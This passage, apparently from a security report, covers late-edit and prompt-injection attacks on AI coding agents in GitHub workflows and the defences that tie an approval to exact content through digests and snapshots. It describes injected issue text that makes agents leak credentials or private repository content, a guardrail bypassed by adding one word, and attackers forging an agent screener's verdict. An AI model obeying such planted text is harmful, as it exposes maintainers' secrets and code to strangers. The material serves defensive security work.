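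Desktop agents leave a gap of similar length. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks. The average time between the screenshot and the resulting action was 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23. In one of Xu's attacks, a program already running on the victim's computer placed a window over the intended button during this gap. The agent clicked the attacker's window in all 45 trials. GPT-4o clicked the same window in 58% of trials and Qwen3.6-plus in none, because those models aimed at slightly different points on the screen.

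### Studies of changes after a person's approval

There is little research on these flaws in agents. Rashidi's July 2026 survey, which went back to January 2023, includes two papers on timing flaws, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues. The true number is somewhat higher. The count leaves out Xu's paper, which had appeared in April, and it would also miss work that deals with timing as a side issue, because the survey placed each paper in a single category.

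In all three studies, the agent itself makes the check by reading a file, a page or a screen. In several papers from autumn 2026, a person approves something first, which is closer to the repository case.

In *Loopjacking*, Arun Kumar (2026) tested whether an approved action could change before an agent carried it out. In Agno AgentOS, a system for running agents, an administrator approved a mock transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. The user who had requested it then continued the task with different details, and the system sent 2,000 units to another destination. The substitution worked in seven releases. A similar one worked in 12 versions of LangGraph Agent Server, but only under a policy that let the requester edit a pending action. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejected the changed action.

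In the Agno test, the approved task waited until the requester continued it, so the attacker could keep the gap open for as long as they wanted. Arun Kumar chose the products to compare different designs and states that the results are not an estimate of how common the flaw is.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a comparable test in a browser, in which a web page changes the recipient of a payment after the user has approved it. According to the paper, the change defeated an ordinary approval prompt outright. Evidence is still missing for changes made after approval to issues, comments, branches and the other repository content that an agent reads.

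*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) examines approvals in coding agents when there is no attacker. Wang set up a project in which committing a change also triggered a script that added other edited files to the commit. A developer who approved the exact commit command therefore had not approved everything it did. In 9 of 20 runs with Claude Code, the commit included an edit the developer had not meant to include. Wang built the project to produce this problem and does not claim that the rate would hold elsewhere.

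*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines a coding agent that several sessions can use at once. While one session was waiting for approval to write to a file, another session changed the file. The first session then wrote its text as approved, overwriting the newer version. The researchers observed this in one live run, which shows that it can happen but not how often.

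*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) has the best figures from real repositories. It examines approvals that cover one file, such as a workflow that deploys software, when the job also reads other files in the repository. In the history of 20 public projects, 542 commits changed at least one file that the job would read, and 296 of them (55%) left the approved file untouched. A check that compared only the approved file with its earlier version would have missed all 296.

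These were ordinary commits by developers, so 55% is not an attack rate. It is also an uncertain average, since one project accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 44%. The figure suggests that the content behind an approval often changes for innocent reasons, so it would be hard to identify an attacker's change just by detecting that something had changed.

### A simple model of the attacker's chances

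Without measured success rates, a simple calculation can show how the length of the gap affects the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the attacker can see the approval event, such as a public comment, and checks for it every p seconds. Making the edit takes another l seconds. The agent reads the content W seconds after the approval.

The approval is equally likely to fall anywhere between two of the attacker's looks, so the attacker notices it after a delay of between 0 and p seconds. The edit arrives in time if this delay plus l is less than W. The probability is therefore

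P = (W − l) / p,

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The following values are illustrative, with p = 0.5 and l = 0.8 seconds:

| Gap W | (W − l) / p | Chance that the edit arrives in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4.4 | 1 |
| 1 second | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.08 seconds | −1.44 | 0 |

With these values, the attacker always succeeds if the gap is at least 1.3 seconds and never if it is 0.8 seconds or less. Cutting the gap from 3 seconds to 1.5 would therefore not help, while cutting it from 1.3 seconds to 0.8 would stop the attack. These thresholds depend on the attacker, though. Someone with a faster connection has a smaller l and may succeed even when the gap is 0.8 seconds or less.

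Using the average gap can also give a wrong estimate. If half the gaps last 0.6 seconds and half last 2.8, the average is 1.7 seconds and the formula gives a success rate of 100%, but the attacker would succeed only half the time because the 0.6-second gaps are too short. An accurate estimate would need the distribution of start-up times for a particular agent, and busy periods would probably make some of those times much longer.

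Attackers may get several tries. If each attempt has a 0.4 chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. But each attempt needs a new approval, and a failed attempt may leave an edit that the maintainer notices.

An attacker who cannot see the approval event, or who edits before it, is like the blind attacker in the browser study. In the example at the start, the maintainer read the issue at 10:20 and the agent fetched it at 10:22. If the attacker knew only that the maintainer would read it sometime in an eight-hour day, a single edit would have at most a 2-in-480 chance, or 0.4%, of falling within those two minutes. An edit made too early would be on the page when the maintainer read it. An attacker therefore has good reason to wait for a visible approval, even though that leaves less time to make the edit.

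Fused tools would not change these odds for the first reading of an issue, because they shorten the pause between two of the agent's own calls, and W in this model begins with the approval event, before the agent has made any call. Suppose an agent takes 3 seconds to start and read the issue, then pauses for 1.7 seconds before its next call. Fusing those calls might reduce that pause to 0.07 seconds, but the attacker would still have the first 3 seconds to change the issue.

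## Whether reviewing once can protect an agent

The attacks described so far support an argument that a single review, made before an agent starts work, cannot protect it. The argument has five premises:

1. The maintainer approves a name, such as an issue number, and the agent reads whatever that name refers to later.
2. The agent chooses further things to read after the approval.
3. A few changed words can change what the agent does.
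4. During a long task, the agent may read the same content several times.
5. The attacker can restore the original before anyone looks again.

If all five premises hold, then however carefully a maintainer reads an issue, the agent can still act on text that nobody approved, and nothing left on the page will explain what the agent did. But some of the premises depend on how the system is built, and several also apply to ordinary programs.

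### How well the premises hold

Approving a name rather than the specific content it refers to is an old mistake. Unix programs made it with path names, and NVIDIA's copy-pr-bot, which contains no LLM, made it with pull requests until NVIDIA required a commit hash. Whether a single review can protect an agent therefore depends on the system.

Unlike a conventional build, which follows a fixed list, an agent can choose what it reads. In June 2026, Mozilla's 0DIN team showed that a review of a repository may cover little of what an agent uses to set up the project. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, the repository looked clean, but routine setup steps could lead Claude Code to fetch harmful code from elsewhere and run it, which gave the attacker a command line on the developer's machine. Whoever runs the agent can remove much of this freedom by cutting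 off its network access, but the agent then can't do tasks that need outside material.

The premise most specific to agents is that their behavior is sensitive to wording. A model cannot reliably separate instructions from other text, as *GitInject* (2026) also observes, so small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In *GitLost*, Levi tried variations of a request that GitHub's guardrails were meant to stop, and reports that adding one ordinary word got it through.

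Text from an issue can also take over a conventional workflow that pastes it into a shell command, a flaw called script injection. The workflow's author can fix this by handling the text only as data. But an agent assigned to an issue has to let the text influence its actions, because the text contains the task.

However, an attacker cannot count on the model to comply. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found 43 real attacks on other people's agents in GitHub issues and pull requests, then replayed them offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Many of the attacks imitated system messages or ordered the agent to run commands, so this figure may not apply to a late edit that asks for an additional, plausible feature, as in the Copilot attack.

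Repeated reading lengthens the gap between approval and use. If an agent reads an issue 3 seconds after approval and again 20 minutes later, an edit made at any time between the two readings can reach the agent, but only if the second reading fetches the live issue. Long-running conventional jobs have the same problem, but their code shows when they read. An agent decides when to read as it works, so a maintainer cannot know in advance how many times it will do so.

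Restoring the original delays discovery, but the attack works without it because the agent has already acted by then. Attackers do this in practice. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) describes a November 2026 campaign that used stolen credentials to add malicious code to repositories. Within a minute the attacker reverted the change, then deleted the workflow run and its logs, often leaving only a skipped number in the run history. The campaign did not target agents, and an outsider who can only edit an issue could not delete those logs or the agent's own plan and code, which still contain the extra work.

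### If the project freezes what the maintainer reviewed

One objection is that these attacks exploit repairable errors in how systems record an approval. A project could freeze the content the maintainer reviewed and give the agent only that.

The objection can be made exact. Let A be everything the maintainer has approved, R everything the agent reads during the task, and c(x, t) the content of x at time t. One review rules out a late edit if

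R ⊆ A, and c(x, t_read) = c(x, t_check) for every x in R, at every reading.

Freezing the content guarantees the second condition. The length of the task and the number of readings then make no difference, and the attacker has nothing to restore. A single review of frozen content can therefore protect an agent from late edits.

The first condition is harder to meet because it requires the agent to read nothing outside A. This is realistic for a small task such as changing a date format, which may need only the issue text and the project's files at a known commit. The maintainer doesn't have to reread all those files, since A can include anything the project already trusts. But upgrading a library may require the agent to read release notes and package code that the maintainer has never seen. The project then has to limit the task, collect and review the extra material beforehand, or accept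 that one review does not cover it.

The software must also wait for the review to finish. Rashidi lists two flaws in Claude Code where it did not. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. In versions before 2.0.65, a malicious repository could send out data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, before the user confirmed trust. Freezing the content would not have helped in either case because the software used it before the check.

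### Reviewing the agent's output

Another objection is that the agent's input matters less than its output. If a person reads everything the agent has produced before the project uses it, they should notice the harmful change. Unlike checking the input, this doesn't require knowing what the agent read. If the attacker has restored the original issue, an unrequested workflow file may even stand out more, since nothing on the issue page asks for it.

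Reviewing an agent's output cannot prevent damage the agent does while it works. In Levi's GitLost test, the agent read a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a comment that anyone could read immediately. In the Copilot attack, the outsider could start the new workflow before a maintainer reviewed the pull request.

A harmful change may also look like part of the requested task. In CodeAnt's test of Claude Code Action, the maintainer asked for a value from the conversation, and the agent put the attacker's value in the right file. Nakibly and Babo found an attack designed to survive output review, aimed at the coding agent of a small Discord game bot. Hidden text accompanied an ordinary request for a new command. It asked the agent to give the requester an unearned reward and suggested encoding the requester's name to make it hard to recognize in the code.

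Reviewing the agent's output is a second review, so anyone who relies on it has accepted that reviewing only before the agent starts is not enough.

More reviews also cause approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop examining each one. Rashidi cites a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and having it stop constantly for approval. Users who choose unrestricted access review nothing, while constant requests give the others a strong reason to approve without reading.

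If tired developers automate their approvals, as adnanthekhan predicted, they may leave the checking to an LLM. An LLM reviewer would not tire, but attackers can target it too. In eight of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, the attacker tried to forge an agent's verdict. In one of these, in Microsoft's agent-framework repository, the attacker claimed that somebody had already reviewed the issue and told the agent screening new issues to let it pass.

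In the November 2026 campaign, the attacker tested the stolen credentials by opening a pull request in each of 61,764 repositories, and 92% of the pull requests were still open when Help Net Security reported on them. This suggests that an attacker can often expect no prompt reaction to a suspicious change. The figure does not measure how carefully maintainers review, because most of the pull requests were in repositories that belonged to the compromised accounts, and many of those repositories may have been inactive.

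### Attacks that worked without a late edit

A third objection is that attackers rarely need to change content between review and use, because reviewers miss harmful instructions that are there from the start. Several findings from 2026 support the first part of this claim, that such changes are rarely needed.

In April 2026, Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed "Comment and Control", an attack on three agents that run in GitHub workflows. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes how text in pull-request titles, issues and comments made the agents reveal credentials. Anthropic's and Google's tools started automatically, but the attack on Copilot needed a person to assign the issue. The Copilot attack used an HTML comment, which GitHub keeps in the raw text but does not display on the page. Guan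 bypassed all three of Copilot's additional layers of protection against leaks. The credentials leaked through an ordinary push to the repository, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

Anthropic responded by blocking one tool the attack had used, and Google responded by adding warnings to its agent's prompt. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither change dealt with the underlying problem, which is that the agents read strangers' text in the same place where they have powerful tools and secrets.

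Levi published GitLost in July. It affected a workflow built with GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that lets teams describe automated jobs in ordinary language. Assigning an issue started the workflow, which could read the organization's other repositories. An attacker needed only a GitHub account. Levi wrote an issue in plain English that looked like a plausible business request, an automation assigned it, and the agent published private content.

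A larger campaign used script injection and did not target models. Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work, found 83 posts in 61 public repositories with shell commands hidden in HTML comments. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) summarizes The Register's report of 29 October, according to which 77 of the posts appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September, from accounts that the attacker had probably taken over. Radware found evidence that the command ran in two cases but could not establish whether the attacker changed any code.

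Ordinary workflow flaws are common enough to make such attacks attractive. Datadog Security Labs found that 38% of organizations had a workflow that was open to script injection or used a dangerous trigger. StepSecurity described another attack in 2026, in which an outsider changed a script in a fork and then posted the comment that made the project's workflow run it. The workflow did not check who had posted the comment, so the attacker could give the approval without waiting for a maintainer.

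These cases differ in whether a reviewer could have prevented the harm:

| Attack | Did a person approve the content first? | Where was the harmful text? | Could a reviewer have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and Control, Anthropic's and Google's tools | No | In titles and comments | No review took place |
| Comment and Control, Copilot | Yes, by assigning the issue | In an HTML comment | Only in the raw text |
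| GitLost | No, an automation assigned the issue | In an ordinary-looking request | Yes, but no review took place |
| Radware's 83 posts | No | In HTML comments | Only in the raw text, and the workflows started at once |
| Copilot race, 2025 | Yes, by assigning the issue | Nowhere until after the assignment | No |

Only one of the attacks without a late edit had to get past a person, so these attacks are poor evidence that reviewers miss things. They are better evidence that many projects let agents and workflows act on strangers' text without review. An attacker who finds such a project has no reason to attempt a race.

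The objection is right that a project whose agent starts on any new issue should deal with that before worrying about late edits. But one-time review is still not enough for projects that require approval, because a late edit works however carefully the maintainer read the original text. Better protection against hidden text could also make late edits more attractive by comparison. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, removing HTML comments stopped every attack, but it would not stop an attacker who adds a visible sentence after the maintainer's review.

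### Evidence of late edits outside research

The known late-edit attacks on agents are researchers' demonstrations. Neither these campaigns nor the published accounts of the flaws in Copilot and Claude Code Action include a confirmed late edit against an agent.

The best systematic evidence comes from Nakibly and Babo, who scanned about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. When they checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 were unchanged, eight had disappeared and one had new text. Seven of the eight that disappeared were bait issues that a single account had posted in its own repositories. Most attackers apparently did not try to remove their text after the agent had had time to read it.

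This census could easily have missed a late edit, though. It covered only text hidden in HTML comments, but a late edit can be visible text. For issues and pull requests created from June 2026, the researchers used a stored copy of the title and body. If an attacker had changed an issue for three seconds and then restored it, the copy would have contained the harmful version only if it was collected during those seconds. In the Copilot attack, the outsider could also delete the intermediate version from the edit history. The remaining evidence would be in the agent's output, GitHub's internal records or a log of what the agent received, and a victim would need a reason to look there.

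Late edits are probably rare now because attackers have easier methods. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that they are rare, since a successful attack could leave no public trace.

### What GitHub treats as a vulnerability

GitHub does not treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. According to adnanthekhan, GitHub's documentation describes the risk and lists a few kinds of text that Copilot does not act on, such as HTML comments.

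The rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest with a category for coding agents, made a similar distinction. According to Rashidi, contestants could win by using a web page, repository or file to exploit an agent in ordinary use. The rules excluded jailbreaks and manipulated output that did not cross a security boundary. This distinction is workable for deciding what a vendor must fix, because models will sometimes follow bad instructions and a vendor cannot fix each case separately. It is less convincing when an agent holds secrets or can write to a repository, because following a bad instruction can then by itself cross a security boundary.

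adnanthekhan's distinction between text that most people would not check and text that nobody could have checked sets another limit. Instructions that sit in a link's address from the start are of the first kind. A late edit is of the second, so GitHub cannot reasonably leave that risk to the maintainer.

The HTML comment in Guan's attack on Copilot is a harder case. A maintainer could have retrieved the raw text, so under adnanthekhan's test it would be something most people would not check. But GitHub controls both what its pages display and what Copilot receives, so it can remove the mismatch for everyone. GitHub had also told users that Copilot ignores such comments, and neither SecurityWeek nor Techzine explains why the attack still worked. GitHub first called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation", then reopened the report and paid Guan $500.

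## Tying an approval to exact content

A single review protects an agent from late edits if the agent reads only the exact content the maintainer approved. To enforce that, a project has to record exactly what content each approval covers. Commit hashes identify code precisely enough. For other content, a program can compute a digest, a short value that a function such as SHA-256 derives from the content. Changing one letter produces a different digest, and nobody has a practical way to find a second text with the same SHA-256 digest.

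Write h(x) for the digest of x. If the agent may read items x₁ to xₙ, the program can list each item's name n with its digest and compute one digest for the whole list:

D = h(n₁, h(x₁), …, nₙ, h(xₙ)).

D changes if anyone edits, adds or removes an item, so a maintainer can approve an issue, its comments and several linked files by confirming a single value. The approval covers only those versions.

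### Why a submitted review is safer than a comment

GitHub's payload for a comment on a pull request contains no commit hash, so NVIDIA now requires maintainers to type one. A submitted review includes the hash automatically. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, each review has an identifier, the reviewer's account, a state such as "approved", the submission time and a `commit_id`.

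Proulx recommends starting privileged jobs from submitted reviews because a review can record which commit the maintainer read. If the contributor pushes commit B while the maintainer is still reading commit A, the job can use that record to fetch A.

Proulx writes that this design "completely eliminates the race condition" because the review records the commit the maintainer was viewing. But if a program submits the review through GitHub's API without specifying a commit, GitHub uses the newest one, so a maintainer could approve a newer commit than the one they read. A tool that submits reviews should always send the hash of the commit it displayed.

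GitHub Security Lab recommends labels over comments for a similar reason, since the event for labelling a pull request includes the hash of its newest commit. A label is still weaker evidence than a review of what the maintainer read, because if someone pushes a commit after the maintainer reads the code but before they add the label, the event contains the hash of that unread commit.

By default, a job started by a review downloads GitHub's trial merge of the pull request into its target branch, so the workflow has to explicitly request the commit hash recorded in the review. Editing or dismissing a review triggers the same event, but neither should start the agent. GitHub's example of a job that runs after an approval checks the review's state but not who submitted it. People without write permission can submit reviews in public repositories, so a privileged job also needs to check the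 reviewer's permissions.

Tying an approval to exact content is harder for pull requests from forks. GitHub gives a job started by a review the same restricted access as an ordinary `pull_request` job. An agent usually needs a credential for its model, which the job can't access, so the agent can't run there. The contributor could also have changed the step that records the approval.

A second, privileged job can solve this if it treats everything from the first job as untrusted. It should use the review's identifier to retrieve the review from GitHub, then check the reviewer, state and commit in that retrieved copy. It should also accept each review only once, because otherwise the contributor could submit the identifier of an old approval to start the agent again.

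Alternatively, a bot that receives review events directly can start the agent through `repository_dispatch`, an event that carries custom data. GitHub limits that data to 65,535 characters, which is enough for a list of digests, but the project may have to store a long discussion elsewhere.

### Issue text and older comments

The issue title and description in the payload may include an edit made after the maintainer read them. Issues have no counterpart to a review's `commit_id`, so the project has to supply one. For example, a bot could save the issue, show the maintainer the saved text and its digest, and accept only an approval that includes that digest.

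The payload doesn't contain the rest of the discussion. The simplest solution is to fetch the comments once, discard any posted after the triggering event, and save the rest. The cutoff has to be based on the event that passed the permission check. Otherwise, as Jha showed, a later label could move it.

A more complete solution is to save each comment from the payload GitHub sends when someone posts or edits it. If someone edits a comment after the approval, the project still has the earlier version, whereas a cutoff alone would drop the comment.

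Any tool that lets the agent reread the issue must return the saved copy too.

### Packages, actions and downloaded files

GitHub's *Secure use* says that pinning a GitHub action to a full-length commit hash is the only way to use it as an immutable release. To substitute different code, an attacker would have to find two different contents with the same hash, called a collision, in SHA-1, the hash function that Git uses here. GitHub also tells users to check that the hash comes from the action's own repository and not from a fork, because otherwise they might pin their workflow to an attacker's code.

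Since August 2025, GitHub has let administrators require these hashes, and workflows then fail if they use an action without one (GitHub, 2025). Even with a fixed hash in the workflow, part of the code an action runs may still change, because the action can call another action by a version tag.

GitHub (2026) announced a plan in March to lock these nested actions too. A workflow would contain the commit hashes of all the actions it uses, directly or indirectly, and a mismatch would stop the run before any job started. GitHub compares this to the Go programming language, whose tools keep a list of package digests with each project. GitHub planned to release a preview within three to six months, but it is unclear whether the feature is available yet.

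Immutable releases protect users who rely on version tags. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* announced on 28 October 2025 that publishers could lock a new release's tag and attached files. According to GitHub's *Immutable releases*, nobody can reuse the tag even if the publisher deletes the release, or deletes the repository and creates another with the same name. The method used against `tj-actions/changed-files` would not have worked on a locked release. But publishers have to turn the feature on, and they can't lock a tag that they move on purpose, such as one that always refers to the newest version 4 release.

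GitHub's documentation is not entirely consistent about the two features. A locked tag also fixes the code, but *Secure use* still recognizes only a commit hash as doing so. The hash remains the safer choice for an approval record because it identifies the code without requiring the maintainer to check whether the publisher locked the tag.

GitHub also creates a signed record of each immutable release's tag, commit hash and files. A project can use this record to check that a downloaded file matches the published one. GitHub's *Verifying the integrity of a release* notes that this doesn't work for automatically generated source code archives, because GitHub creates them only when someone requests them. A project that needs the source can fetch it by commit hash instead.

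Package managers often use lock files, which list exact versions and digests. The installer must refuse a package that doesn't match, and the agent must not be able to update the lock file and install the new version under the same approval. If an install script downloads another file, the project has to save and check that file too.

Tying an approval to a web page's exact content requires a saved copy of the page. For a remote tool, the agent's software can save the tool's description and check for changes at each connection, but the project can't hold the tool's code to the approved version, because that code runs on someone else's server.

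### From approval to the repository

A project could combine these measures in the following procedure:

1. **Record the approval.** Save the approver's account, the event's identifier and time, and the commit hash or digests that the maintainer approved. Check that this account had permission to start the agent.
2. **Build the snapshot.** Save the issue text from the payload, the code at the approved commit, the permitted comments, and any linked pages or packages the task needs. Compute a digest for each item and compare it with the approved value.
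3. **Protect the snapshot.** Store it and the approval record where neither an outsider nor the agent can change them.
4. **Compare before reading.** Each time the agent requests an item, check its digest against the record. Refuse any item that is not listed.
5. **Stop if a check fails.** Do this if an item is missing or different, if more than one event could be the approval, or if the program can't complete the comparison.
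6. **Check again before writing.** Confirm that the approval still stands and that the branch the agent will change is still at the recorded commit.

The fourth step enforces both conditions for relying on one review. The digests ensure the agent receives the approved version, and the list stops it from reading anything the approval doesn't cover.

The fifth step needs particular care because a check that silently fails can look like one that passed, as happened in Jupyter. Proulx advises aborting the job if a script expects a time and receives nothing. Developers can test the check by removing a required value and making a late edit. Jha recommends a similar test in which another user reapplies the label while the approved job is waiting or starting.

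Jobs can also fail for ordinary reasons, and someone may restart them an hour later. Jha points out that retries, reruns and resumed jobs can also break the link to the original event. A rerun should use the saved snapshot, or require a new approval if the project has deleted the snapshot.

The check before writing, unlike the earlier ones, protects other developers' work. The agent may have worked for twenty minutes from an approved commit while others changed the same files. Its input was correct throughout, but its output could still overwrite their changes. There is also a short gap between this check and the write. Git closes part of it by combining the check and the write in one operation, normally refusing a push if the branch has gained commits that the sender doesn't have. Forcing the push would remove that protection.

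### An issue edited two seconds after approval

Suppose a maintainer approves an issue at 14:00:00 that asks for a new date format. At 14:00:02 the issue's author adds a request to change the build, and at 14:00:03 the agent reads the issue. The text did not change between the maintainer's reading and approval, so the payload contains the text the maintainer approved.

| Method | Comparison | What the agent receives | Does the method detect the edit? |
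|---|---|---|---|
| Live fetch | None | The date request and the build request | No |
| Trigger cutoff | Last edit at 14:00:02, approval at 14:00:00 | Nothing from the description | Yes |
| Snapshot | Digest of the saved text, recorded digest | Only the date request | Only if the program also checks the live issue |

The trigger cutoff prevents the attack but leaves the agent without its task. A snapshot lets the agent continue safely with the approved version, even if the edit goes undetected, because the saved text hasn't changed. The project might still want to compare the live issue with the snapshot, since an edit at that moment could be an attack or an important correction. If they differ, the project could stop the run, or let it continue and notify the maintainer.

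The methods also differ if the author restores the original text before 14:00:03. The cutoff still excludes the description because its last edit came after the approval. The digest of the live text matches the recorded digest again, so comparing them doesn't reveal the edit. This doesn't matter for protecting the agent, but a project that wants to investigate attempted attacks should also keep the edit times.

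Unlike timestamps, digests don't depend on clocks. GitHub's API gives times in whole seconds, so if an approval and an edit are both marked 14:00:00, a program can't tell from the timestamps alone which came first. If it accepts text with the same time as the approval, it could let the edit through, but if it rejects that text, it could leave out something that was approved.

### A linked page changed instead

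Now suppose nobody edits the issue, but it links to a page that explains the date format. The maintainer reads the page before approving the issue at 14:00:00. The page's owner changes it at 14:00:02, and the agent opens it at 14:00:03.

| Method | What the agent receives | Does the method detect the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Live fetch | The changed page | No |
| Trigger cutoff for the issue and comments | The changed page | No |
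| Snapshot of the issue only, with open access to the web | The changed page | No |
| Snapshot of the issue only, with no access outside it | Nothing, and the run stops | No, but the page is missing from the list |
| Snapshot that includes the page | The approved page | Only if the program also checks the live page |

Extending the cutoff to the page would not help much, because the only available edit time would come from the website, and the website's owner controls that time.

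Including the page helps only if the program saves the version the maintainer read. If it waits until the approval event to fetch the page, at 14:00:01, it could save a change that the owner made at 13:59, after the maintainer had read the page. Every later comparison would then succeed even though the maintainer never saw that change.

The project can avoid this by building the snapshot before the review. The maintainer reads the saved page and issue at 13:58 and approves D, the digest of the whole list. The agent later receives the same copies. This also protects against a website that sends different pages to maintainers and agents, because both read the saved copy instead of contacting the website.

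### What the maintainer has to see

A digest of an issue's raw text also covers anything hidden in it, such as HTML comments. The review page therefore has to show everything the agent will receive, or the program has to remove the hidden parts before the reviewer or the agent receives the text.

The approval button should send the digest of the version on the maintainer's screen, rather than ask the server for the newest one, in case someone edits the text while the maintainer is reading. If the server then finds a newer version, it can refuse the approval and show the change. GitHub's normal button for assigning an issue does not work this way, so a project would need an additional approval tool to get this protection for issue text.

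Asking a maintainer to approve exact content is reasonable for a small issue, but a maintainer who has to approve forty package files is likely to check only the list of names or the changes since the last version. The record then shows which files the maintainer accepted, but is poor evidence that they read them. A project can reduce the work by accepting code it already trusts and closely reviewing only new material.

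### The cost of freezing content

A snapshot leaves out any useful edits made after it was taken. If a reporter edits an issue at 14:00:02 to say that the bug affects only one version of the program, an agent working from the 14:00:00 snapshot won't have that information. It may work on the wrong code, and the maintainer will have to approve the corrected issue and restart the agent.

Hossen's study of ordinary commits suggests that projects would need new approvals often, which would add to approval fatigue. Showing the maintainer only what changed since the last approved version makes each review faster, but the maintainer also needs access to the complete text because of the gradual changes that *MCP-38* warns about.

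Pinned versions also need maintenance. GitHub says Dependabot does not create vulnerability alerts for actions pinned to a commit hash, so it will not warn a project that uses a vulnerable version. It can still propose newer versions, but someone has to review them.

Some tasks require live data. An agent asked why a service is failing needs its current logs, and one asked to upgrade a package may need the latest warnings about it. A project could have an agent without secrets or write permission collect and save this material. The maintainer would then approve the saved copy before another agent changes any code. This works for release notes but less well for a failing service, whose state may change during the review. For such a service, the project can save what the agent read for later investigation, but nobody will have approved it beforehand.

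If someone accidentally posts a password in a comment and then deletes it, a snapshot may still contain it. Projects therefore need to restrict access to snapshots and decide how long to keep them.

Identifying content exactly also doesn't make it safe. In GitHub's example of an insecure `pull_request_target` workflow, the job downloads the pull request by its commit hash and then runs its tests. The hash guarantees that the job receives that commit, but the contributor's code still runs with access to the project's secrets. The newer checkout step blocks this download unless the workflow's author sets `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, a name GitHub chose so that reviewers would notice it.

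The same is true of issue text. If a maintainer overlooks a harmful request that was in the issue from the start, the snapshot will preserve it, every digest will match, and the agent will receive the request exactly as the maintainer approved it.

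## Limiting and detecting the damage from a late edit

A project can't always freeze everything its agent reads, and a check meant to stop a late edit can fail. The damage then depends on the agent's permissions and on what happens to its work afterwards.

In its June 2026 guidance on AI workflows, Microsoft recommends that no workflow combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A stranger's issue should count as untrusted input even after a maintainer approves it, because the stranger can still edit it. A coding agent that works on such issues has to change files, so under this rule it must not have access to secrets or sensitive systems.

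### A read-only token

GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product in Levi's GitLost test, gives the agent a read-only token. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent submits proposed changes, such as a comment or a pull request, and the system holds them until the agent has finished. Separate jobs with write permission then make only the kinds of change that the workflow's author has allowed, up to a set number.

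A late edit therefore can't make the agent push directly to a branch or rewrite other people's issues. A read-only token would also have blocked the attack RyotaK described, in which an outsider used a stolen job token to edit a trusted user's issue.

The agent can still put harmful content into a permitted change. GitHub gives pointless issues and objectionable links as examples. Broad read access is also dangerous if the agent can post publicly, as it could in GitLost.

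An attacker may be able to steal a secret even from a read-only agent, because the agent needs a key to use its model. Microsoft found that Claude Code could remove such keys from the environment of the commands it ran, but its file-reading tool could still read them. In a lab test, a prompt injection made Claude reveal the key in a slightly altered form that GitHub's secret scanner did not detect. Anthropic blocked this route on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

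GitHub's design keeps the model key in a proxy, a separate program that passes the agent's requests to the model, so an attacker who controls the agent can't read the key there. But GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns against relying on the proxy to authenticate requests from other code running alongside the agent, so an attacker might still be able to use the model at the project's expense. Microsoft recommends using a separate key for each workflow and setting alerts for unusual use, which would limit the loss and help the project notice it.

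### Workflow files and secrets

An agent that is not given secrets can still expose them if it can write a workflow that receives them. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, Copilot receives only the secrets that a project sets aside for it, not those the project's workflows use. That separation would not have prevented the theft in the 2025 attack, because the secrets went to a workflow that Copilot had written.

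Proulx advises projects to revoke any bot's permission to change workflow files if the bot doesn't need it. He also recommends a repository rule that lets only administrators push changes to the workflow directory, though GitHub may not offer such a rule for every plan and type of repository. Either measure would have stopped the Copilot attack when the agent tried to commit the new workflow. Both also prevent the agent from making legitimate changes to workflows.

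An attacker can still target the scripts that existing workflows run. Suppose a trusted workflow runs the project's tests after every push, and a late edit asks the agent to change the test script. The workflow file stays the same, but the job runs the new code. GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows gives an example of an additional check for changes to the workflow directory and to the scripts in `package.json`, a file that lists a JavaScript project's packages and commands.

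Proulx's last line of defence is to keep important secrets in a GitHub environment with a required reviewer. A job that needs those secrets must wait until another person approves it. Unlike GitHub's hold on workflows that Copilot triggers, this requirement applies regardless of who starts the job. In the Copilot attack, the outsider could still have started the workflow but would not have received these secrets without approval.

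The reviewer's approval doesn't protect secrets stored outside the environment. A job that doesn't use the environment starts without waiting for approval and gets its usual access token, which could write to the repository in adnanthekhan's demonstration. The approval is also a new time of check, so the job should then fetch a fixed commit rather than a branch, which could have changed since the review.

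### Restricted network access

GitHub uses a firewall to limit Copilot's internet access by default. *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that projects could add sites to the allowlist, remove GitHub's recommended sites or turn the firewall off. GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall* warns that without the firewall, Copilot can connect to any host.

The firewall makes it harder for an agent to send code or secrets to an attacker's server. It also blocks linked pages on sites that are not on the allowlist, so a late change to one of those pages doesn't reach the agent. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its pull request, which may be the first sign that something in the task has changed.

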